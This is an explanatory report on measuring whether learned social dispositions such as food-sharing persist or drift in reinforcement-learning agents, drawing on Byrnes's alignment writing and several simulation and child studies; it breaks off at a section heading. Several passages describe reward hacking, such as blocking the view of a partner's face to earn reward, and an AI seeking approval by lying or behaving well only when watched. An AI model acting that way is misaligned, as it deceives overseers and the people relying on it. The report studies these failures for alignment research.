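# Measuring how social dispositions persist or drift over a simulated agent's lifetime

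## What is measured, and why a learned disposition can change

A social disposition is a lasting tendency to treat others in a certain way, such as helping them or sharing with them. An artificial agent, here a program that controls a body in a simulated world, can develop such a tendency as it meets other agents and learns from what happens to it. It can also lose the tendency if it keeps learning. To find out whether early generosity lasts, a researcher has to follow one agent through its whole simulated lifetime, from untrained to mature, without its learning being reset.

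### Learning from reward

The agents learn by reinforcement learning. At each step, an agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. A designer writes the reward function, the rule that computes this reward. Here the function stays fixed for the agent's life, so the reward is called innate. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and learning adjusts the policy to earn more reward over time.

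"More over time" usually means a discounted sum: the reward now, plus γ times the next one, plus γ² times the one after that, and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The agent cannot wait until the end of its life to find out how well it did, so it learns a value function, which estimates the discounted reward to come from its current state and changes whenever experience contradicts it. An agent that has never eaten attaches no value to the sight of food, even though its first bite will produce a reward.

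Some agents also learn how their world works and use this world-model to predict what an action would lead to. For example, the world-model might include the fact that a neighbour gets hungry at night, while the agent's learned values make a fed neighbour worth a long walk. Either can change without the other, and the agent's conduct may change as a result.

### The learning and steering subsystems

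Much of the interest in lasting social dispositions comes from a theory of the brain by Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety. *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering* (revised January 2026) divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum. It learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are random early in life and become useful only through experience. The steering subsystem, essentially the hypothalamus and brainstem, sends it reward signals. This second subsystem does not learn from scratch; the genome specifies its reactions, such as goosebumps in the cold. In Byrnes's deliberately oversimplified example, a human brainstem might reward high social status and a squirrel's might reward burying nuts, so humans and squirrels develop very different interests despite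 having similar learning subsystems.

The steering subsystem cannot directly represent abstract ideas such as debt or popularity, so an innate social drive has to rely on simpler cues. True generosity develops in the learned part of the system, which can change.

Byrnes proposes to use this arrangement in "brain-like AGI", a future AI with human-level general ability that learns by the brain's principles. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he explains that its source code would have a slot for the reward function, and programmers would have to decide what to put there. He writes that if the reward function of MuZero, a program that learns by planning ahead, always returned zero, the program would emit random outputs forever, so leaving the slot empty would not produce kindness. His *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* takes human social instincts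 as a starting point, chiefly Sympathy Reward (reward from another's pleasure) and Approval Reward (reward from another's good opinion).

All of this is hypothesis, both about the brain and about future AI. Nobody has publicly shown a brain-like AGI. Byrnes himself says that connectionist neuroscientists such as Randall O'Reilly would accept most of the learning-from-scratch picture, while most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, would strongly disagree. *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, an Asterisk article by a researcher with related ideas, calls the synthesis remarkable but does not test it. Whether or not the hypothesis is right, the measurement problem arises for any agent with a fixed reward function and changing values.

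### Why one good test is not enough

A reward function shapes behaviour through the agent's experience so far, so a test at one moment measures the combined effect of reward and experience. Byrnes warns in the *Notes* that human drives operated in human bodies, in human cultures and at human speed, so nobody can assume that the same drives would produce the same conduct in a machine.

An agent may behave well early on only because it has not yet found an easier way to get the same reward. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes describes learning as a process that fits motives more and more closely to the reward function, until they fit its errors and edge cases too. A designer who tests too early might also reject a good reward function, because an agent that learns from scratch begins with no social behaviour.

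*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) raises a similar complaint about robots that keep learning after release. A fixed test set measures the policy at only one point in time, and the robot partly decides which experiences it will have next. The second problem seems especially troublesome for social behaviour, because an agent that visits its neighbour less often gets fewer chances to learn that visiting is worthwhile, so a small drop in visits could lead to further drops.

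### An agent that shares food

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) presents a simple model of a sharing agent, based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh with a neighbour that had none. In the smallest version, a Possessor has food and a Partner does not. Each has an energy level, High or Low. High drops to Low with probability 0.1 at every step, and Low stays Low until the agent eats. The Possessor can EAT, which sets its own energy to High, or PASS, which sets the Partner's to High.

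Reward in this world is relief. Each energy level carries a "drive", a measure of how far the body is from its desired state: about 0.05 for High and about 3.0 for Low (the negative logarithms of 0.95 and 0.05). The reward is a constant times the fall in drive from one step to the next. If only the Possessor's own body counts, passing food never pays, since each PASS is a step on which its own energy may run down. Yoshida and Man then coupled the two bodies:

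total drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

Feeding a hungry Partner now lowers the total by about 1.5, half the relief that a hungry Possessor gets from feeding itself.

Whether the Possessor regularly passed food depended on the coupling. A Possessor that could see the Partner's hunger but was not coupled to it rarely passed food. Coupled Possessors did pass food, and kept both agents going for long stretches. Those that could also see the Partner's state were more likely to pass food when the Partner was Low, while those that could not see it passed food often, regardless of the Partner's state. Yoshida and Man measured sharing in test runs of 1,000 steps after training, and did not track it over a longer lifetime.

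Suppose that life went on. Give the agent the same coupled reward, sight of its partner's hunger, a world-model to plan with, a bigger world with strangers in it, and learning that never switches off. Early on it learns to share. In 100 test meetings with a hungry partner it hands over food in 80, and with a well-fed partner in 10. (These numbers are invented, as are the ones that follow.)

The agent's sharing could then persist, spread or fade. If it persists, the agent still feeds its hungry partner about 80 times in 100 much later, after finding richer feeding grounds and learning to build shelters. If it spreads, the agent feeds hungry strangers in 70 meetings out of 100, up from 10 at first. If it fades, the agent feeds even its old partner only 25 times in 100, although nobody has changed the reward function.

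An agent may feed its partner less over its lifetime because it has come to value other pursuits more, because it has learned, correctly, that the partner can now feed itself, or because it has become worse at recognising hunger. Yoshida and Man have suggestive evidence on the last of these. In one set of runs, the Possessor could not see the Partner's energy and had to infer it from an outward expression, using a decoder that it trained on its own body. In a slightly larger grid world, coupled agents that also received these expressions directly kept the pair alive for an average of 2,625 ± 499 steps with a trained decoder and 1,125 ± 802 with an untrained one. These margins are wide, but the decoder's estimate also entered the reward calculation, so a fixed reward formula can produce different rewards as the agent's reading of others changes.

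### Disposition, persistence and drift

To count any of this, the words need exact meanings. Take a fixed set of test situations. For situation *s* at age *t*, let *q*(*s*, *t*) be the probability that the agent helps when the other agent is in need, and *b*(*s*, *t*) the probability that it does the same thing when the other has no need. The difference,

*h*(*s*, *t*) = *q*(*s*, *t*) − *b*(*s*, *t*),

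is the help that responds to need. The **strength** of a disposition is the average of *h* over the test situations. Its **range** is the set of situations in which *h* exceeds a threshold that the researcher fixed beforehand. For the food-sharing agent, strength towards the partner starts at 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. One act of sharing says almost nothing about either quantity.

A disposition shows **persistence** between two ages if its strength and range both stay within a margin, also fixed beforehand, while the agent continues to learn. Without the learning condition, a frozen agent would pass automatically. **Drift** is a change in strength or range, in either direction, that is larger than measurement noise and still present at later tests. By this definition, the life in which sharing spreads to strangers and the life in which it fades both contain drift, even if the first change is welcome.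 Results too noisy to distinguish persistence from drift are inconclusive.

Whether a study finds drift can depend on its choice of baseline. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) tracks the values of personas that language models play in repeated conversations, and counts a persona as drifting if its position over the whole conversation history differs from its position in the first two conversations. For the most stable model, only 1.9% of personas drifted by the strict criterion. But the whole history includes those first two conversations, which must reduce any measured difference, so comparing early conversations with late ones would show change more clearly. The simulated population also had a distorted spread of values even where individual drift was low, and stability is worth little if the starting values were wrong.

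### Skill, habit and good conduct for an audience

Measured social behavior can decline without the underlying disposition fading, or stay steady without the disposition ever having existed. One possible cause of a decline is a loss of skill, the ability to carry out the act. In Yoshida and Man's grid world, an agent shares by walking to the right-hand end, picking up food, carrying it to the left-hand end and passing it over. An agent that has forgotten any part of this sequence will look selfish. One check is to give it a selfish reason to make the same journey. If it still fails, the problem is its skill.

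A habit is an action that a situation triggers regardless of what the action achieves. The coupled Possessor that could not see its Partner's hunger behaved outwardly much like this, though giving blindly was a sensible policy for it. Subtracting *b*, the rate of giving to those who need nothing, keeps such behaviour from being counted as a response to need.

A strategy that benefits the agent only while someone is watching is harder to detect. Byrnes discusses this worry at length in the *Notes*, as an argument between his inner pessimist and optimist. He notices that when he feels tempted to lie, he pictures being caught. The pessimist concludes that a far more capable agent could find lies with no chance of exposure, and then nothing would hold it back. The optimist answers that Byrnes hardly minds annoying people when he is confident he is right, so pride in honesty must influence him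 more than fear does. Byrnes ends up believing that sturdier motives exist but do not arise automatically. He also suspects that seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. The corresponding test for the food-sharing agent is whether it still shares with a hungry partner when no observer is present.

Another approach is to make helping take more effort than it did in training. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023) does this by widening the barren strip between fruit patches, so that a tall agent must go further out of its way to knock down fruit that a short agent has failed to reach. If the tall agent keeps helping, its help looks less like a trade for its own benefit. A drop in helping proves little on its own, because an agent with a coupling of 0.5 has a real stake in its partner but still gains more immediate relief from feeding itself when both are hungry. Tests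 at different ages therefore have to hold the agent's own hunger and the effort of helping constant, or researchers will mistake the effects of a temporary food shortage for a change in disposition.

### The missing lifetime study

Searches of preprints found no study that follows learned prosocial behaviour through a full simulated lifetime using both a repeated set of behavioural tests and probes, which are simple models used to extract information from an agent's internal activity. Such a study may exist in a journal that the searches did not cover. Its components do exist separately.

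*Value Internalization* (2024) is the closest in subject. A simulated caregiver rewards one agent whenever another reaches a green square. A boulder blocks the square, and the rewarded agent learns to move it. With an internalised reward, a signal it has learned to produce for itself, the agent keeps helping in new environments. This is evidence that the disposition carries over to new settings, but it offers little evidence about how the disposition changes with age. *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents* (2021) instead controls upbringing. It compares ten agents reared with groupmates and ten reared without, over 1,200 training episodes, then tests them in a single later phase of 30 episodes.

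The timing of the measurements comes from other work. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) evaluates learning agents at six successive states on episodes not used in training, and in some runs reverses a rule halfway through to see how quickly the agent replaces the old one. It measures capability, not conduct towards others. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) concerns dispositions, and calls for repeating the same battery of tests, or a calibrated rotating version of it, at intervals throughout an AI system's use.

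## How continued innate reward reshapes learned values

An agent with a fixed reward function keeps learning how much reward to expect from its actions throughout its life. The learned value of sharing stays stable as long as sharing earns about as much reward as the agent predicts. When sharing earns less, its value falls, and the agent eventually switches to an action it values more.

### The value update

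Suppose that the food-sharing agent has come to expect a reward of 1 each time it hands food to its partner. Call this prediction *V*. The agent hands over the food, receives a reward *r* and compares the two. The difference, *r* − *V*, is the prediction error, and the agent corrects *V* by a fraction of it:

*V* ← *V* + *a*(*r* − *V*)

The arrow means the right-hand side replaces the old *V*, and *a* is the learning rate, here 0.1. If a delivery earns no reward, the error is 0 − 1 = −1 and *V* drops to 0.9. The next unrewarded delivery gives an error of −0.9, and *V* drops to 0.81. After ten unrewarded deliveries, *V* is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

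Sharing can stop producing reward even if the reward function stays the same. In Yoshida and Man's coupled world, reward is relief from hunger, so feeding a partner that has already eaten produces none. If the partner finds its own food and is never hungry when the agent arrives, *r* is 0. If it is hungry on half the visits, *r* averages 0.5. If each delivery starts to feed a second hungry animal as well, and that animal's relief also counts toward the agent's reward, *r* might rise to 1.5.

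| Average reward per delivery | *V* after 10 deliveries | *V* in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 1.5 |

These figures follow from a general formula. If the reward stays at *r*, the value after *n* updates is *r* + (*V*₀ − *r*)(1 − *a*)ⁿ, where *V*₀ is the starting value. As *n* grows, (1 − *a*)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the starting value matters less with each update. An agent that learned to share early and one that learned late therefore approach the same *V* if both keep sharing and earning the same reward.

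The learning rate determines how long this takes. An unrewarded value halves in about seven deliveries at a rate of 0.1 and in 69 at 0.01. In a study of only 20 deliveries, slow learning could therefore look like persistence. The value also fluctuates when rewards vary. If the partner is hungry at random on half the visits, *V* stays around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.11, so two checkpoints can differ by that much without any drift.

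Behaviour can change more suddenly than the value beneath it. Say that foraging is worth a steady 0.6 to the agent, and that it always picks the more valuable option. It goes on sharing through five unrewarded deliveries, by which time *V* has fallen to 0.59, and then it stops completely. From then on there are no deliveries, hence no errors, and *V* stays at 0.59. If the partner goes hungry again, the agent will not find out that sharing pays unless it sometimes tries options that look worse. (How fast sharing recovers once its rewards return is something a researcher can measure by restarting a saved copy.)

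Rewards often arrive several steps after the decision that led to them. Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, deals with this by correcting each prediction against the next one:

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + *a*[*r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)]

Here *s* is the agent's current situation, *s*′ is the next one, and γ is the discount factor. The agent no longer has to wait until the end of the trip to learn, because it uses the value of the place it has just reached as an estimate of all the reward still to come.

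Suppose γ = 0.9 and a trip has two stages, setting out with food and then standing beside the partner with it. While passing the food earned a reward of 1, standing beside the partner was worth 1 and setting out was worth 0.9. On the first trip after the reward stops, the agent reaches its partner and finds the situation as valuable as it expected (0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0), so the value of setting out does not change. It then passes the food and receives no reward, and the value of standing there falls to 0.9. The value of setting out starts to fall only on the second trip, when the error is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09. After ten trips, standing beside the partner with food is worth 0.35, but setting out is still worth 0.66. A researcher who counted trips could therefore see the decline later than one who counted hand-overs.

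Whether a learned value drifts when the world changes depends on which situations the agent can tell apart. An agent that sees whether its partner is hungry can store one value for feeding a hungry partner and another for feeding a full one. If the partner is hungry less often, the value of feeding a hungry partner stays at 1, and the agent makes fewer deliveries. An agent that cannot see hunger has a single value for both cases, and that value drops to the average reward across them.

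### Over-sculpting and under-sculpting

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes uses "sculpting" for the way such updates bring an agent's desires, roughly its learned values, ever closer to the reward function. A programmer might welcome this if the reward function were exactly right, but Byrnes thinks every reward function proposed so far rewards some behaviour its programmer would hate. For example, if the reward depends on people's feedback, an agent can increase its reward by kidnapping their families to force good ratings.

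Suppose the food-sharing agent's reward depends on its partner's outward expression of hunger. If the agent accidentally blocks its view of the partner's face, it stops seeing signs of hunger and receives a reward. The prediction error is positive, so the value of blocking the view increases, just as the value of sharing did earlier. The update is the same whether the designer intended that way of earning reward or overlooked it.

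This is over-sculpting, and AI researchers call its result specification gaming or reward hacking. An agent learns only from what it has tried or can predict, so a loophole it never encounters or predicts doesn't change its desires. Continued reward moves those desires closer to the reward function, but how close they get depends on how widely the agent explores.

The opposite danger is under-sculpting, in which updates stop or run too rarely, and the agent keeps desires that no longer fit its situation. One consequence, which Byrnes considers fairly minor, is that the final desires depend on accidents, such as which ones the agent acquired first or even the random seed of the run. With a fully sculpted agent, a researcher can at least study the reward function and ask which strategies would score well.

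Byrnes worries far more about changes in the agent's concepts. An agent that values "helping" has attached that value to a loose set of associations, which changes as the agent learns. Eventually it meets a case that fits some of the associations and violates others. His example is whether talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith would help them. People facing such a case think it over and consult their social instincts again. An agent whose values no longer update may have nothing comparable to consult. It might form a preference more or less at random, or do nothing. It might also replace the old concept with new ones that start out neutral, and so become indifferent. A commenter on the post doubts that the problem is so severe, since current language models already reason about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases using intuitions they learned in training.

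As a compromise, a designer could let the agent learn until it behaves well and then switch off all value updates, much as machine-learning engineers use early stopping when a model starts to fit the noise in its data. Early stopping works if the true pattern is simple and the model learns it first, but Byrnes doubts that agents learn good motives first. "Don't mislead people" and "don't get caught misleading people" both require the agent to model what others believe, but the other person gets annoyed as soon as the agent is caught, so Byrnes expects an agent to learn the second rule earlier. Stopping its updates would then preserve the wrong motive, however early the designer did it.

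Likewise, a designer who freezes the agent's values when it feeds its hungry partner 80 times in 100 also freezes whatever mixture of motives led it to share. The world-model has to keep learning for the agent to do anything useful, so the frozen values would depend on concepts that keep changing. Freezing could also make the agent somewhat less competent, because learned values partly store conclusions that it would otherwise have to work out again, though Byrnes thinks a designer could get around that.

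For these reasons he prefers selective limits, though he offers no finished scheme. A designer might cap the size of some updates, or allow them only in certain situations, just as human compassion may update only when other people are present. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he describes going back and forth between the two dangers, rejecting each approach in turn. He now leans towards letting updates continue, as they do in human life, and hopes that a capable agent would use foresight to protect the values it cares about.

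In the same work, Byrnes partly corrects his earlier association of paused updates with kindness. He now thinks that pausing by itself produces things like phobias and risk aversion, and that kindness comes from a reward function aimed at the right target, such as the agent's belief that someone else is happy. This matters for measuring persistence because an irrational fear can be extremely stable.

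### How Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward may drift

Sympathy Reward turns negative when an agent thinks a friend is suffering. Approval Reward is the special case in which the friend's feeling is about the agent. An agent gets Sympathy Reward when a friend enjoys a meal, and Approval Reward when the friend thinks "how kind of you to bring it". Byrnes believes the two lead to different kinds of desire.

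By his account, Sympathy Reward mainly creates a desire for an outcome, more pleasure and less suffering, regardless of how it is reached. His extreme case is a superintelligence that straps everyone to tables and gives them heroin. In the food-sharing world, an agent might learn to keep its partner fed by penning it in beside the food. A test that counted meals would show perfect persistence, or even improvement, although the agent's treatment of its partner had changed completely.

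Sympathy also gives an agent a reason to look away. Noticing a friend's suffering is unpleasant, and the agent can end that feeling either by helping the friend or by ignoring the suffering. Byrnes observes that people make this choice constantly and half-consciously, partly according to which option feels better. Ignoring a hungry partner takes no walking and uses no food. If the agent learns that ignoring works, it will share with fewer and fewer others, even if it still feeds every hungry animal that it cannot avoid seeing. Tests would need to include situations where the agent is free to turn away.

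Values learned from Approval Reward are more likely to drift towards whatever the approving person can see. Byrnes imagines an AI that wants the approval of a man called Hugh. Only some of the occasions on which Hugh approved involved honesty, but he expressed approval on all of them, so Byrnes expects the AI to learn to seek expressions of approval, by lying if necessary. A food-sharing agent with Approval Reward might end up feeding its partner only when others are watching. It might also share less if its companions came to admire hoarding.

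Byrnes thinks the signs of both rewards flip for enemies, so that an enemy's pain becomes pleasant and provoking an enemy becomes satisfying. If a designer also copied this flip into an agent, a quarrel could suddenly turn the agent against its partner without any change in the reward function. He suggests leaving the flip out by making the agent always regard everyone as a friend, although he is not certain that the rest of the mechanism would then work as it does in people.

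### Whether desires for outcomes win in the end

Byrnes argues that in people, Approval Reward also grows into pride in being honest or helpful and respect for what others want, and that these limit the cruder effects of sympathy. An agent with both rewards would want to bring about certain results and to act in certain ways, but it is unclear whether the balance between these desires would last.

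He sets out his worry in the *Notes* as an argument with himself. An agent might want a world of pure pleasure and also want to obey social norms. Without breaking any norm, it could gradually shift the norms, perhaps unintentionally, until they permitted what it wanted. A desire for a result keeps the same target, whereas a desire to behave well depends on human opinions, which the agent can influence. Over a long enough period, the desire for a result might override the desire to behave well.

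Byrnes replies that this makes the desire to behave well implausibly short-sighted. An agent that cares about its conduct could notice the pattern in its own behaviour, dislike it and change course. He concedes that human norms drift, but nobody is in charge of them, whereas a single powerful AI could plan ahead. He adds that infinitely strong Sympathy Reward would override every other motive and vanishingly weak Sympathy Reward would do nothing, so some strength in between should influence the agent without taking over. Arguing the pessimistic side, he answers that nobody knows what that strength is, and that an agent must still trade off good conduct now against good results later. He ends up thinking that the problem could really occur in practice, but that he was wrong to consider it unsolvable in principle.

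No experiment supports either side of this argument. The reply also depends heavily on the agent's foresight. A small simulated agent that cannot represent its own habits over thousands of steps drifts with local incentives, much as human culture does. The argument from the two extremes makes it plausible that a balanced setting exists, but does not show that the same setting stays balanced throughout a lifetime. As an agent gets better at producing outcomes, the rewards for doing so may grow while the reward for an honest act stays about the same. Only repeated tests on an agent as it learns could settle whether this happens.

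### Changed values and changed beliefs

An agent can stop sharing because its values have changed, but also because it has learned something about the world. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* illustrates the difference with human examples. Someone who tries a new activity and enjoys it gains a new desire, and someone who becomes depressed may lose an old one. Learning that the capital of Uganda is Kampala adds a fact without changing what the person wants. The fact can still change what they do, because decisions depend on both what people want and what they expect to happen.

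Suppose a planning agent values feeding a hungry partner at 1, feeding a full one at 0, and foraging at 0.6. It must decide whether to set out before it can see its partner, so it multiplies the value of feeding a hungry partner by the probability that the partner is hungry. If it believes that probability is 0.9, the trip is worth 0.9 and it goes. Later it learns that the partner has found a berry patch and lowers the probability to 0.4. The trip is now worth 0.4, so the agent forages instead, even though it still values feeding a hungry partner at 1.

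In another life the probability stays at 0.9 while the value falls to 0.35, so the trip is worth about 0.32 and the agent forages, as it did in the first life. A researcher can tell the two lives apart by putting a visibly starving partner right next to the agent. This raises the probability to 1, so the first agent shares at once (1 against 0.6) and the second does not (0.35 against 0.6).

This works neatly because the example keeps values and beliefs in separate places. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to do the same, and he therefore thinks a desire can exist without showing in behaviour. He wants to visit Paris, for example, but has never been there. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, expects one large learned structure that holds beliefs and desires together. If Wentworth is right, nobody will be able to identify a value by inspecting a particular component, and the evidence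 will have to come from tests like the one with the starving partner.

The two routes also affect each other. An agent that wrongly concludes that its partner is never hungry stops visiting, and so misses the rewards that would have kept its value for sharing up to date. New beliefs can become new values over time. A commenter on Byrnes's post gives the example of utilitarianism, which hardly anyone held before the 18th century. It started as abstract reasoning, but some people have now lived with it long enough to feel it viscerally.

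### Rewarded helping in young children

Psychologists have studied a related question, whether children rewarded for helping continue to help when the rewards stop. In *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (2008), Warneken and Tomasello tested 36 German children of about 20 months. An adult at a desk dropped an object, such as a pen or a paper ball, and tried unsuccessfully to reach it. The child could help by handing it back.

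In the treatment phase, the adult responded to this help in one of three ways, with 12 children in each group. In the first group, the adult said "For this, you get a cube" and gave the child a toy cube to throw into a machine that jingled. In the second, the adult thanked and praised the child. In the third, the adult took the object and carried on without a word. The phase ended once the child had helped five times, which took 5.9 trials on average, with no significant difference between the groups.

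The test phase had nine more trials, and nobody received a cube or any praise. The experimenters put a musical toy with lights in the opposite corner so that a child would usually have to leave it to help.

| Earlier response to helping | Trials with help in the test phase |
|---|---|
| Toy cube | 53% |
| Praise | 81% |
| No response | 89% |

Children who had received cubes helped in fewer than five of nine trials on average, compared with eight for those who had received nothing. The difference between praise and no response was not statistically significant. Only two of the 36 children stopped helping altogether, and both had received cubes. The groups were small and contained only willing helpers, since ten other children left their parent's side but helped fewer than five times, and eight more would not leave it.

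The simple update rule cannot explain this result by itself. If helping is rewarding in its own right and a cube adds to that reward, the value of helping should rise while the cubes last and then fall back to where it began. It should not fall below the value for children who never received a cube for helping, yet those children helped far more. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that the cubes led children to see helping as a means of getting something better, rather than as something worth doing in itself. That would be a change in the children's understanding as much as in their values. The children might also have been disappointed when the cubes stopped, or have taken it as a sign that the adult wanted help less.

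An earlier study is consistent with the idea that helping is rewarding in itself. *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children* (Warneken, Hare, Melis and colleagues, 2007) found that children's helping without external reward did not fall significantly over repeated trials. If nothing had rewarded the children, the update rule would predict a decline.

Other studies support the effect of material rewards, though not uniformly. Warneken and Tomasello cite 1989 work by Fabes and colleagues in which rewards reduced later helping among 6- to 12-year-olds. In *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing* (2016), Ulber and colleagues found that rewards also reduced later sharing among 3-year-olds, who had to give something up to share. In *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas* (2024), Zapata repeated the helping experiment with 4-year-olds and reports that none of the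 rewarded children stopped helping in the test phase. Zapata considers this consistent with the original, but the original effect was mostly a drop in how often children helped, which can happen without any child stopping.

In an apparently conflicting result, Guttmann and colleagues found that more 4- and 5-year-olds helped after hearing that they would get a reward for it. *Preschoolers' Helping Motivations* attributes the conflict to a difference in design. These children heard about the reward before they helped, while the children who later helped less had helped first and been rewarded straight afterwards, which led them to attribute their helping to a desire for rewards. The two findings can both be true, so a designer who gives a simulated agent a bonus for its first acts of sharing should expect more sharing while the bonus lasts, and should compare the agent afterwards with one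 that never received it. The experiment with 20-month-olds tested the children straight after the rewards, so it doesn't show whether they were still less helpful a week later.

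## What can hold a disposition in place

Sharing loses value for an agent when the agent shares, gets less reward than it predicted, and learns from the difference. If any of these steps is missing, the disposition to share can outlast the conditions that produced it. The agent may have learned to reward itself for sharing, so that the shortfall never occurs, or its designer may have permanently included the recipient's welfare in the reward function. Learning may also pause in the situations that would weaken the disposition, and an agent with enough foresight can avoid those situations.

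Researchers have built some small agents that reward themselves and some that have a built-in stake in a partner. There is much less evidence for paused learning and deliberate avoidance, and the evidence in this report comes mostly from Byrnes's arguments about people.

### A reward the agent learns to give itself

In *Value Internalization*, Frieda Rong and Max Kleiman-Weiner model what happens when a parent is no longer there to praise a child. Their learner moves around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles and one green square. It can turn in place without penalty or step forward for a penalty of 0.045. Whenever it reaches the green square, a simulated caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 and the program shuffles the grid. An episode lasts 20 steps.

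With those numbers, a trip causes no net loss if it takes at most eight steps forward (8 × 0.045 = 0.36). Once the caregiver has gone, every step forward is a loss, so the best policy is to stay put.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner removed the caregiver after 6,000 episodes, halfway through the run. Averaged over ten runs, learners that kept their caregiver went on improving until they levelled off near the best possible performance, while the plain learner's performance dropped quickly to zero. Its learning was working properly, since the green square no longer gave a reward.

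They then gave the learner an internal reward model. This is a second neural network that takes in the current state and the chosen action, and predicts how much the caregiver would reward that action. While the caregiver is present, the agent stores the social rewards it receives and trains the model on them. Arrivals at the green square are rare, so a model that always predicted zero would nearly always be right. To prevent this, the training batches contain a balanced mix of reward sizes. When the caregiver leaves, the prediction takes the place of the missing reward:

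total reward = movement cost + *P* × caregiver's reward + (1 − *P*) × predicted reward

Here *P* is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise, and the movement cost is negative. With this addition, the learner kept reaching the green square as often as learners that still had a caregiver. Its policy was still learning, but the internal model had no new rewards to learn from, so the model kept rewarding the same thing.

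The internal model also helped in unfamiliar grids. Some learners first trained in grids with one block, then moved to grids with five, where they learned from internal reward alone for another 6,000 episodes. On 100 held-out episodes, they did significantly better by the caregiver's standard than learners whose networks stayed frozen after the move. They did not differ significantly from learners that received the caregiver's true rewards in the new grids, though ten runs could easily be too few to detect a modest difference. The internal model's task is easier than the policy's because it only has to evaluate one action in one situation, whereas the policy has to get a whole route right.

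Helping lasted in the same way. In the boulder task, a second player stands still until the learner clears its path, and the caregiver rewards the learner when that player reaches the green square. After the caregiver left at 2,400 episodes, the plain learner stopped helping, but the learner with an internal model kept helping in newly generated grids.

This is fairly direct evidence that a learned social disposition can survive the loss of its original reward. It is weaker evidence that the learner helped because help was needed. The second player was stuck at the start of every grid, so the experiment measured *q*, the rate of helping when help is needed, but could not measure *b*, the rate when it is not. It is therefore unknown whether the learner would also have moved boulders that were in nobody's way. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner raise a related worry that if the caregiver rewarded the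 learner as soon as it moved the boulder, which might seem more natural, the learner would come to treat moving boulders as the goal.

An internal model can also preserve the wrong thing. When the researchers trained the model on one twelfth of the data, the agent's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but the agent reached fewer goals. It had found a loop that earned internal reward without reaching the green square. A researcher who tracked only internal reward would have seen steady improvement.

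The amount of upbringing seems to matter a great deal. In Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's measurements, each doubling of the number of social rewards cut the model's error about tenfold. If that rate holds over the whole range, one twelfth of the data means an error nearly 4,000 times larger. Because feedback takes the caregiver's time, they suggest that a learner is ready for independence once the improvement from another piece of feedback is worth less than the time it takes. But even a perfect internal model keeps rewarding whatever the caregiver rewarded, whether or not anyone still benefits.

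### A built-in stake in another's welfare

A designer can do without a caregiver by putting the partner's welfare into the innate reward function. The total drive of Yoshida and Man's coupled agent includes half of its partner's drive, so feeding a hungry partner lowers the agent's own drive and rewards it every time, no matter how old the agent is. If the agent forgot how to share, it could relearn from the same reward.

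In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) compared four kinds of agent, with or without coupling, which they call "affective empathy", and with or without sight of the partner's energy, which they call "cognitive empathy".

They tested all four in the EAT-or-PASS world, the grid world (a row of five squares), and an open field where both agents roam, gather food and can give it to each other. In the field, an agent whose energy falls below −0.7 cannot move until its partner feeds it. At each step, an accident can lower an agent's energy to that level with probability 0.0005.

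In the two larger worlds, as in the simplest one, only coupling kept the pair alive for long. This is most surprising in the field, where even an uncoupled agent has a selfish reason to rescue its partner, because it will probably need rescuing itself one day. Discounting may explain why this reason had no effect. An agent has an accident about once in 2,000 steps, and with γ at 0.99 a reward 2,000 steps away is worth almost nothing.

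Yoshida and Man ran their later experiment, which used the decoder for outward expressions, both with and without coupling. The table shows the average number of steps that both agents survived in the row of five squares, with 95% confidence intervals from 20 runs.

| Agent | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Uncoupled, sees the expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Uncoupled, sees the decoded energy | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
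| Coupled, sees neither | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Coupled, sees the expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Coupled, sees the decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

Energy in this world falls by 0.003 per step, and a run ends if either agent's energy reaches −1. A partner that starts at the ideal level of 0 and never eats therefore lasts about 333 steps. The uncoupled pairs survived for about that long, so their partners probably starved. Training the decoder clearly helped the coupled agents that could also observe their partner, but for agents with coupling alone, the two intervals overlap.

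Coupling can fail if the agent misreads its partner. Both agents in these experiments expressed their energy through the same fixed network, so a decoder that worked on the agent's own body also worked on its partner's. A partner that expressed its energy differently might get no help, or get food it didn't need.

Yoshida and Man trained the agents for a fixed number of steps, from 25,000 in the simplest world to 20 million in the field, and kept the coupling on throughout without weakening it. They did not bring in a new partner or add other ways to earn reward, and in the two smaller worlds the partner could never learn to feed itself. The results show that a stake in a partner's welfare can produce sharing, but not whether a weight of 0.5 would still be enough to keep an agent sharing once it had discovered more rewarding things to do.

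### Learning about people only in their company

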